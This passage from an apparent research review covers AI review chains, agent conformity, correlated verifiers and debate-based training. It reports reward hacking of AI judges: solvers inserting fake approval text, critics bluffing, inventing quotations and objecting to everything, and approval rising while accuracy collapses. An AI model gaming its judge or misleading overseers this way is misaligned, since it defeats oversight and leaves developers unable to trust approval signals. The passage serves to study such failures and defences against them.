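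The agents discussed one player at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. Successful teams overturned a wrong consensus, and agents improved most when they changed their minds in response to valid reasoning. A team's success depended mainly on how well its members reasoned and how much they differed. The order of discussion and whether agents could see one another's confidence mattered little. Pressure from the majority still prevented some corrections.

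Mixing different models does seem to help in some other experiments. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, the group with one copy of each model gained 5.6 points on general knowledge and 3.4 on mathematics, though it lost 1.2 on common sense. Carro and colleagues' mixed panels corrected mistaken minorities more often than they misled correct ones, but their panels of identical models did not.

### Whether newer models hold out better

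Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters or models from 2024, well behind those that companies use for review today. Hao and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Facing three wrong peers and one right one, the newer Qwen3-Plus was only 2.1 points less likely than GPT-4o to abandon a correct answer.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on choosing a word to fill the gap in a sentence. Each model did this 100 times alone, then 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen a particular alternative.

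All six models moved toward the group's word, but only when that word was plausible. If the model sometimes used the word itself, it chose it 22 points more often after hearing from one participant and 49 points more often after hearing from ten. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. With ten, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model had never used the word, ten participants raised the word's share by 30 points when its meaning was close to that of the model's favorite, and had no effect when its meaning was very different.

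Several words can fit a sentence, so moving toward the group was not necessarily a mistake, and the models might be firmer about facts. But if the same pattern holds in code review, recent models would reject an absurd verdict no matter how many other reviewers endorsed it. They would still be easy to sway toward an error they already half believed. "The deleted check was redundant" is such an error, because it is true of every route to the refund function except one.

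## Whether an early error grows or is corrected in chains and large groups

Most experiments on AI peers stop after a few rounds, but a company's review system keeps running, and later reviewers can read earlier verdicts. An early mistake then has more chances to spread and to reach a reviewer who notices it.

Hashemi and colleagues tested whether an early error grows or is corrected in populations of hundreds of agents. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. Some markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and songs that took an early lead there tended to keep it.

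### Thirteen models choosing songs

Hashemi and colleagues used 48 newly generated songs, which were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents did this without seeing one another's choices. Another 16 groups of 720 agents per model, called worlds, could see how many recommendations each song already had. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and eight listed the most recommended ones first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

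The agents that chose alone showed how appealing each song was to that model. To measure how far a world departed from this, Hashemi and colleagues calculated

Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

where p(i) is song i's share of the recommendations in that world and q(i) is its share among agents that chose alone. The sum is zero if the shares match. In randomly ordered worlds, it was on average about nine times as large as for the people in Music Lab, and in worlds ordered by popularity about four times as large. For small shifts, the sum grows with the square of the change, so a ninefold divergence would mean that shares had moved about three times as far. The comparison with people is also rough, because they listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations.

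The first 30 agents in a world, about 4% of the total, strongly influenced the outcome. When popular songs came first, these agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' independent appeal did for all 13 models. When the order was random, this was true of 12. The gap was most extreme for Gemma 3 4B in the worlds ordered by popularity, where the correlation between early and later shares was 0.998, compared with only 0.118 between the songs' appeal and their shares. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two figures were much closer, at 0.858 and 0.779, and some of that early agreement may reflect shared taste. Among people, appeal was a much better predictor than early choices in random order (0.740 compared with 0.316), and early choices were the better predictor only when popular songs came first.

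More capable models were less susceptible. When popular songs came first, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, and Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. When songs were in random order, the correlation was weaker (−0.55) and just short of statistical significance.

People differed most consistently from the models in self-correction. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world. Among people, popularity moved closer to independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, it moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change was near zero when popular songs came first. With capable models, popularity strayed less from independent appeal but did not reliably move back toward it, though it might have in a longer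 experiment.

This experiment tested popularity and taste, not arguments about facts. There was no right song, the agents saw counts instead of reasons, and they were not rewarded for accuracy. An agent that liked an unpopular song could add one recommendation but could not explain what the others had missed, whereas Reviewer B could do so by naming the old refund route.

The experiment does resemble code review in one way, because agents could recommend only songs they had chosen to read, so an early favorite attracted attention as well as approval. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent read 12 songs instead of four, divergence fell, though the main patterns remained. Reviewers with limited time might read the files colleagues have already discussed and never open the one with the old route. Hashemi and colleagues also cite a test closer to factual review, in which seven agents dealt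 with misinformation. Groups with more connections between members agreed sooner but were more likely to settle confidently on a wrong answer.

### Errors that no reviewer can see

Each reviewer in a chain can examine the work itself, so later reviewers should remove errors that the first one missed. They remove fewer if they miss the same errors as the first.

Suppose that 20% of an AI's outputs are wrong and that each reviewer catches 80% of the errors it is able to see. A tenth of the errors are invisible to every reviewer. An output passes only if all of them approve it, and for simplicity they never reject correct work. After k checks, the share of all outputs that are wrong yet approved is

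0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ᵏ)

| Checks | Wrong yet approved | Invisible share of those errors | Wrong yet approved if no errors were invisible and checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 36% | 4% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 74% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 93% | 0.16% |

The share never falls below 2%, no matter how many reviewers the company adds. The last column makes the chain look slightly worse than it should, because reviewers who can see every error also catch more of them to begin with. But even if three independent reviewers each caught only 72% of errors, the same as the first reviewer in the chain, 0.44% of outputs would be wrong yet approved.

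The third reviewer in the chain is as careful as the first, but catches only 21% of the errors that reach it. Most of what the first two let through is invisible to the third as well. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what this selection does in general. In Han's model, every error has its own probability, α, of passing a check. If correct answers always pass, the odds that an answer is right after k approvals are

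(initial odds) / (average of αᵏ over all errors)

If α is the same for every error, each approval multiplies the odds by the same amount and the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of checks. Han proves that if α varies at all, each approval adds less evidence than the one before. If the values of α run smoothly up to 1, the failure rate falls only as a power of the number of checks. If some errors always pass, the failure rate cannot fall below a fixed level, and in the example above at least 2 of every 82 approved outputs are wrong.

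Assuming that checks are independent understates the error rate by a factor that grows quickly with the number of checks. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are wrong, a check catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation between two checks of the same error is 0.3. After five approvals, 4.7% of approved answers are wrong, about 20 times the rate expected if the checks were independent. After ten, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times the expected rate.

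Real checkers also reject correct work, so adding checks can do harm. Han extends the same example to checkers that pass a correct answer 67% of the time on average. The share of approved answers that are right rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then the chain has rejected most of the correct answers, because few of them pass nearly every time they are checked, while the errors that nearly always pass remain.

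Han tested the theory only on simulated data. Two verdicts per known error are enough to estimate the correlation, but the floor is much harder to estimate. With five verdicts per error, a simulation in which some errors always passed looked almost the same as one in which they passed 97% of the time, although only the first has a floor. A tenth may also be optimistic when a model checks its own work. Han cites Tsui's test of 14 open models, in which an average of 64.5% of a model's own errors survived its check, even though the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

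Han proposes using a different kind of check instead of adding more of the same kind. If running the code caught 80% of the errors that no reviewer could see, the floor in the worked example would drop from 2% to 0.4%. Using a reviewer model from another company would probably help less, because AI judges from different companies often make the same errors.

### When later reviewers read the earlier approvals

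Han's checkers never see one another's verdicts, but reviewers in many chains see earlier verdicts. If any reviewer can reject the work, later reviewers see only approvals.

Even one earlier verdict can make a reviewer much less likely to correct an error. When Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on campaign messages, showing it a wrong label cut its corrections by about half.

Suppose that each visible approval similarly halves the share of visible errors that the next reviewer catches, from 80% to 40% and then to 20%. Three reviewers would then let through

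0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 3.7%

of all outputs as wrong yet approved, instead of 2.1%. Further reviewers could never bring this below 3.4%. The errors that raise the floor from 2% to 3.4% are ones that any of the reviewers could have found. Each approval makes the next more likely, so this is a persuasion cascade, although the halving is an assumption. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested one earlier label, not a growing stack of them.

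Telling reviewers to ignore earlier verdicts has had mixed results. On the campaign messages, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy and cut the share of correct judgments that flipped to the wrong label by more than half, to 4.3%. On a task with numerical scores, a similar warning did not reduce the effect of the earlier score, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased that effect by nearly half. Kapetanovic and colleagues think the direct safeguard is not to show reviewers the earlier verdict.

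AI reviewers may be easiest to sway on difficult cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites Temkit's test of 12 models, in which positive or negative remarks earlier in a conversation shifted later judgments most when the model was uncertain. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined single handoffs and found that the second agent's answer moved toward the particular wrong answer it had received, even though it had enough evidence to correct the first agent.

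Later agents in a chain often do not see the original evidence. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) models a chain in which a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer each receive only the previous agent's text, with no source documents. The probability that an invented claim escapes detection rises from 24.6% at the first stage to 89.3% at the last. Each rewrite can remove evidence that a later reviewer needs, so the share of invisible errors is not fixed as it was in the worked example. If Reviewer A passes on a summary that says "redundant check removed" instead of the code, Reviewer C cannot find the old route. It is therefore more useful to check the original work early than to review a summary later.

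Having reviewers start fresh does not fully solve the problem. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which some reviewers saw only the work and others also saw the conversation that produced it. Those who saw only the work scored 28.6% on a combined measure of errors caught and false alarms, compared with 27.1% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also describes a test in which a second round of review by the same model worsened the results and raised the number of false alarms by 62%.

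### When to believe a lone dissenter

Hiding verdicts protects reviewers from a confident mistake, but it doesn't help a group whose members each hold part of the evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic tested such groups by having four agents choose between two options, such as two investments or two properties. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents decisively favored the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

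An agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic compares this to human discussions, in which people often don't mention a fact that only they know, or stop pressing it once a consensus has formed. Having the agents vote separately would probably have failed too, because so much of what each agent knew pointed to the wrong option.

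Another of Anthropic's experiments tested for the opposite fault. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using partly overlapping reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might lie. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy held at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

More skepticism would help a listener with the lying scout, but it would also lead a group to dismiss the one member with the decisive fact, and more openness would do the reverse. Anthropic concludes that "turning a simple dial" cannot fix both problems. If true and false claims look alike to Reviewer C, and C accepts 90% of the true ones, it will accept 90% of the false ones too. To accept fewer false claims, C must either accept fewer true ones or find a way to tell them apart. The scout experiment provided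 a way because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout. In the group discussions, nobody else could confirm the decisive facts, so they looked like a lone liar's claims.

Anthropic inferred this trade-off from two separate experiments and did not vary how skeptical a given model was. Mythos 5 also did well in both experiments, so a better model can improve on both sides of the trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo provide more direct evidence, according to Hashemi and colleagues. Across 23 models, the measures they tried generally made a model more resistant to wrong peers but less receptive to correct ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and receptiveness on exam questions whose answers a model could derive, but the trade-off persisted on graduate-level science questions and short factual questions. A model often cannot test a peer's claim when it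 has to recall the answer rather than work it out.

People handle the same problem with institutions that treat different claims differently. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and that people who lie risk their reputations. Agents mostly lack such arrangements. A simple one for a review system would be the rule suggested earlier, that the other reviewers must examine any specific objection before a change goes through.

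### A thousand agents with nothing to decide

A large group can also settle on an answer when there is no evidence to weigh. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, split evenly across the group. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current opinion and asked it to choose which one to support. The agents had no memory, received no reward for agreeing and could not see their own earlier choice.

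Nearly all of the ten models followed the same formula. If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first is

½ × (1 + tanh(β × m))

De Marzo and colleagues use a number β, which they call the majority force, to measure how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent picks at random. In a group split 60 to 40, an agent with β = 1 joins the majority about 60% of the time, so the split tends to persist. With β = 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, a group of N agents needs a β of about half the natural logarithm of N, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

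Most models followed the majority less strongly as the group grew, which limited how large a group could reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-4 Turbo's result at that size comes from a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tendency to follow the majority was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

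More capable models followed the majority more strongly in this experiment but resisted it better in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, possibly because an agent choosing between two letters can only go by the majority, while one that has read a song's lyrics can judge for itself. This experiment shows that a large group can lock in an arbitrary choice. It does not show that the group would keep to an error when its members had evidence against it. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code.

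In a follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy, on which models have their own preferences and so a reason to resist the majority. They tested nine models on 100 such pairs, according to *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026). Groups of 50 often became stuck for a long time on the opinion their members would not have chosen alone, because early exchanges happened to produce a majority for it. A small number of agents that never changed their minds could also convert the whole group, which kept its new opinion after the experimenters removed them. If reviewers behave like this, withdrawing Reviewer A after the others have accepted its mistake would not correct them. However, the agents were discussing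 opinions, so none could prove another wrong.

When this happens depends on the model and on what the group is deciding, as well as on the group's size. Researchers at City St George's, a university in London, rewarded randomly paired agents for picking the same word and found no single size at which a group's behavior changes.

Measuring how a single agent responds to others may be a better guide. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. One agent's response, measured in that setting, was enough to predict how far a post would spread through a whole network. Predictions failed when the measurement ignored how many accounts the agent followed. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how agents in six kinds of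 workflow amplified, weakened or corrected mistakes in the messages they received during knowledge and reasoning tasks. A model built from those measurements predicted how the conditions would rank by how badly errors spread. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the real one, compared with 0.47 for a simple statistical fit. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about a review chain by giving Reviewer C the same faulty change with no approvals attached, then with one, then with two.

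## Whether training rewards truthful or merely convincing arguments

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody trained the participants to win. Training is the hardest test of a checking scheme because it finds whatever the judge approves and makes it more common. The model can therefore learn to rely every time on a mistake that the judge rarely makes.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Reward hacking is when the model learns to score well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

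Suppose the coding agent from the refund example proposes sound changes 60% of the time and ordinary unsound ones 39% of the time. The remaining 1% are unsound but come with a note that the reviewer always believes. The reviewer approves 90% of the sound changes, 20% of the ordinary unsound ones and all of those with the note. If each round of training scales each kind's share in proportion to its approval rate, the mix shifts as follows.

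| Rounds of training | Changes approved | Changes that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 40 | 95% | 47% |
| 60 | 99% | 10% |

For the first four rounds, training does what the developer wants. After that the agent gets worse, slowly at first, but the approval rate never falls, so a developer who can see only that rate has no reason to stop.

### Approval without accuracy

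In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school math problems. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning, so its accuracy was low. During training, the share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded right answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and approval was not inflated, so the inflation came from using the model's verdicts as the reward, not from the training method.

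Other judges accepted the same errors. When a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model all had to approve an answer, 44% of wrong answers passed before training and 65% afterward, although only the Qwen model had taken part in the training. Using the three-judge panel as the reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. This is a worse problem for panels than shared errors alone, because training pushes the model toward wrong answers that all the judges accept.

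Zhou's remedy for these problems was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was merely told to recompute the problem. This is like having Reviewer C examine the refund function before reading Reviewer A's note. The judge has to be able to solve the problem, as this one could 93% of the time. On programming problems, answering first made the smallest judge slightly worse.

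The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right has less room to exploit the judge. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason, it started out right 84% of the time, and the gap was 8.6 points. But overseers most need help with difficult work, where models are wrong more often.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on similar problems in 12 pairings with eight judges. No pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than four points. When the smaller model trained against the judge it learned to fool most thoroughly, its accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's approval rose from 62% to 100%. When Wang rewarded right answers instead, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, while the smaller model's accuracy held steady with no clear gain. The judges may therefore not explain why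 the smaller model failed to improve, but they probably caused its large drops in accuracy.

Wang measured the depth of the hacking as

(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

where f₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training and f is the share it accepted later. The result is 0 if the judge has become no easier to fool and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start usually ended up with lower scores (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But size was no guarantee. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families scored 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

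A larger lead over the model did not reliably protect the judge. In two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner, 3.5 times sooner in one of them. But nearly all the judges were larger than the models they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the model.

The errors could be very simple. One answer that fooled the strongest judge had the correct number of pictures drawn by each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known flaws a model exploits when it trains against a particular judge, so that developers can screen judges beforehand.

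### Training with an opponent

Zhou's and Wang's judges worked alone. An opponent might have pointed out that 5, 8 and 28 do not add up to 31.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as debaters were trained to win, but did not improve as lone consultants were trained to persuade them. The debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions, and half of those answers were wrong. The experiment therefore could not show whether training against an opponent leads a model to give better answers of its own.

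Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on hard competition-style mathematics. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved the problems, and Bob, who critiqued her solutions. In one arrangement the judge saw only Alice's solution, and in the other it also saw Bob's critique. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself, slightly more than Alice could at the start. Neither arrangement used the correct answers in training, but a comparison run rewarded Alice for giving the correct answer.

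| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

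Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer with no correct answers to compare with cannot tell when the peak has arrived and would get the 72.6% model only by happening to stop at the right moment. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell after the peak while the judge's approval kept rising, whereas with Bob it leveled off near its peak and stayed there for much of the training.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

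(a × b − c × d) / √((a + c) × (a + d) × (b + c) × (b + d))

Here a is the number of right answers the judge approves, b the number of wrong answers it rejects, c the number of wrong answers it approves, and d the number of right answers it rejects. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves 66 of those and 8 of the wrong ones scores 0.55. If it later approves 72 of the right ones and 23 of the wrong ones, its score falls to 0.08, even though 74% of its verdicts are still correct. In the experiment, the score declined steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer when it had a critic.

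When Alice was alone with the judge, she learned to include passages made to look like approval from the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice reasoned that any of the first seven letters might remain and that letter 9 would come next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The judge agreed. A critic could have pointed out in one sentence that the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or that the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed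 some of the other remaining letters. For each set of k letters remaining from the first seven, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704.

Skill at fooling the judge also carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics. Alice's reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones when it depended on correct answers. The gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge, even when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on all kinds of problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few problems and use it on all the others.

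### When the judge is weaker

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Alice learned to fool this judge sooner than the ordinary one. A critique slowed the judge's decline, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With both, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was under the ordinary judge with only a critique.

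Rebuttals made no difference with the ordinary judge in preliminary tests, and they had hardly changed verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments without training. They seem most useful when the judge cannot work out the answer and has to rely on the debaters.

The arguments themselves were less encouraging. Bob often bluffed, invented quotations from Alice's solution or accused her of misreading the problem, and he easily swayed the weakened judge when Alice gave no rebuttal. Alice turned to capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals. However, the judge looked at the mathematics more closely after hearing both sides, which Kenton and colleagues treat as tentative evidence for the extra round.

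Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but the reward soon outweighed the instruction, and accuracy peaked at a level similar to the ordinary runs. When they also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, the judge performed worse, but Alice still learned to solve the problems. This is encouraging, though an instruction in a prompt is a mild test. They did not test a model that had already learned to pursue a harmful aim.

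### What the critic learned

In most runs, Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. But Bob's reward rose only when the judge rejected Alice's solution. Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did.

Kenton and colleagues report that in early trials without a word limit, Bob, the critic, won almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. They think a debater will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players. Their main result comes entirely from runs that limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. It therefore supports debate only when the critic is restricted, and the earlier trials are evidence against unrestricted debate.

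Alice's training suffers when Bob always wins because it depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. If the judge approves 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, right solutions get 0.5 more reward on average. If Bob's critiques reduce those rates to 4% and 2%, the difference is only 0.02, which random variation in the judge's votes can easily hide.

One drawback of word limits is that Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The limits also did not make him honest. At 150 words he used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy held up. Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any objection he might raise.

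Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie. After training, they would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob matters only for his effect on her, and a critic who exaggerates can still be useful. But if a company kept Bob to review code, he would habitually report faults whether or not there were any. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose accepting an answer whenever Bob raises no objection. That would also fail, because a Bob trained this way almost always objects.

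Rewarding Bob for honesty was hard, even with the correct answers available. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for judging Alice's solutions himself, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts changed too rarely, or were too noisy, for Bob to learn much from them.

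### Why a similar experiment looked worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also used a weaker AI judge to train a solver and a critic on mathematics. The solver's accuracy also rose in that work, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

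A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as right solutions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge approves 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct work, but a right solution still earns three times as much reward on average. So a rise in the solver's accuracy doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts are sound.

Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems, most of which Wells and colleagues' model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve and check before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 500 to 600 words. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. Also, when most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find, so it can win more often only by inventing some.

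Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critic became dominant on harder problems when they used more capable models and set no word limit. Wells and colleagues' critics could write several hundred words, compared with at most 150 in Kenton and colleagues' main runs. The limits on the players therefore probably explain much of the difference in how the critics behaved, but they do not explain why accuracy rose in one experiment with a dominant critic and collapsed in the other. Neither team varied difficulty and critique length separately, and Wells and colleagues' published curves come from a single run of each arrangement.

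### Whether the critic has to improve too

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a substitute in 2026. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the combinations. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each player made several attempts and used the one that did best with the judge. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

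(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favorite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. More draws select more strongly for what the judge prefers, which roughly imitates training.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by 20 points even without a critic, and rebuttals again helped. On formal proofs, a critique helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the solver reason at greater length worked better than debate.

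Selecting the best critiques and rebuttals made no detectable difference overall. Arcadia Alignment concludes that most of debate's benefit in these tests came from having a critic at all, not from the critic trying harder to win. Kenton and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from preliminary training runs, in which fixed critics did no better than no critic. They call it essential to train Bob alongside Alice.

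The difference between selection and training may explain the conflict. Selection picks the best of a few attempts at one question, so a solver cannot learn a trick that works against the same critic on every question. Training lets the solver learn such tricks, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method would miss them. A fixed critic might therefore withstand ten attempts but fail after thousands of training steps. The selection experiment also had only 28 questions in its main analysis and was too noisy to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

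### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to remove the advantage of obfuscated arguments. The prover split claims about long reading passages into smaller claims, and the estimator gave each a probability. Larger commercial models decided whether the final claims were true. The prover and estimator both started from Llama models with 1 billion parameters, and later from models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

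Neither player learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The smallest prover changed little from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had the passage, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the ones they were supposed to support.

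Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not reliably lead to behavior that models can learn, and that scale is not the only problem. The evidence for this is weak because, as they acknowledge, the models were small, the debates were shallow and the rewards were noisy. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version for only 120 rounds, which took four days. They also did not measure obfuscation, and because the prover could not divide claims sensibly, the experiment did not test whether the protocol discourages hidden flaws. It does show that the near-optimal play the theory assumes is hard to achieve, and that a developer cannot obtain it just by setting the right rewards.

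### When there is no answer key

Most of these experiments used mathematics or code because the experimenters could check the answers and see when the judge was wrong. But developers need AI judges most for work that has no such check, such as writing, open-ended research or deciding whether code will be easy to maintain. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to such tasks.

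Research plans are probably harder to judge than mathematics. In mathematics, a critic can point to a false step and the judge can test it, but a critic who calls a research plan unpromising may have nothing comparable to point to. The judge then has to rely more on how persuasive the criticism sounds. Zhou's remedy also requires answers that the judge can match exactly, and two good research plans may not resemble each other.

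Even in mathematics, Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a solution could count as correct despite faulty reasoning. A judge that spotted such a fault still had to work out the answer itself to know whether Alice deserved to win. This may have made debate look less useful than it would be if the judge only had to rule on a specific flaw. Reasoning is much of what people want from research advice, but the experiments did not measure whether the reasoning improved.

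Training can reward a critic for being useful rather than for winning. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes training a critic based on whether its criticism identifies a real weakness, whether the writer acts on it and whether the text then improves in that respect. This removes the incentive to object to everything. But an AI judge still decides what counts as a weakness and an improvement, so the critic could learn to exploit that judge.

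Experimenters also need a way to tell whether training has worked. Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models and using the verdicts of a stronger, separate judge in place of the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had already tried something similar, without debate, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as the standard, trained smaller judges to imitate them, and then trained other models to score well with the smaller judges.

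Judges that gave a score without reasoning were easy to exploit. The models they trained got higher and higher scores from them, but those models' scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the models they trained also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b. The two kinds of judge had differed much less on a fixed test before training, so that test was a poor predictor of how well they would work in training.

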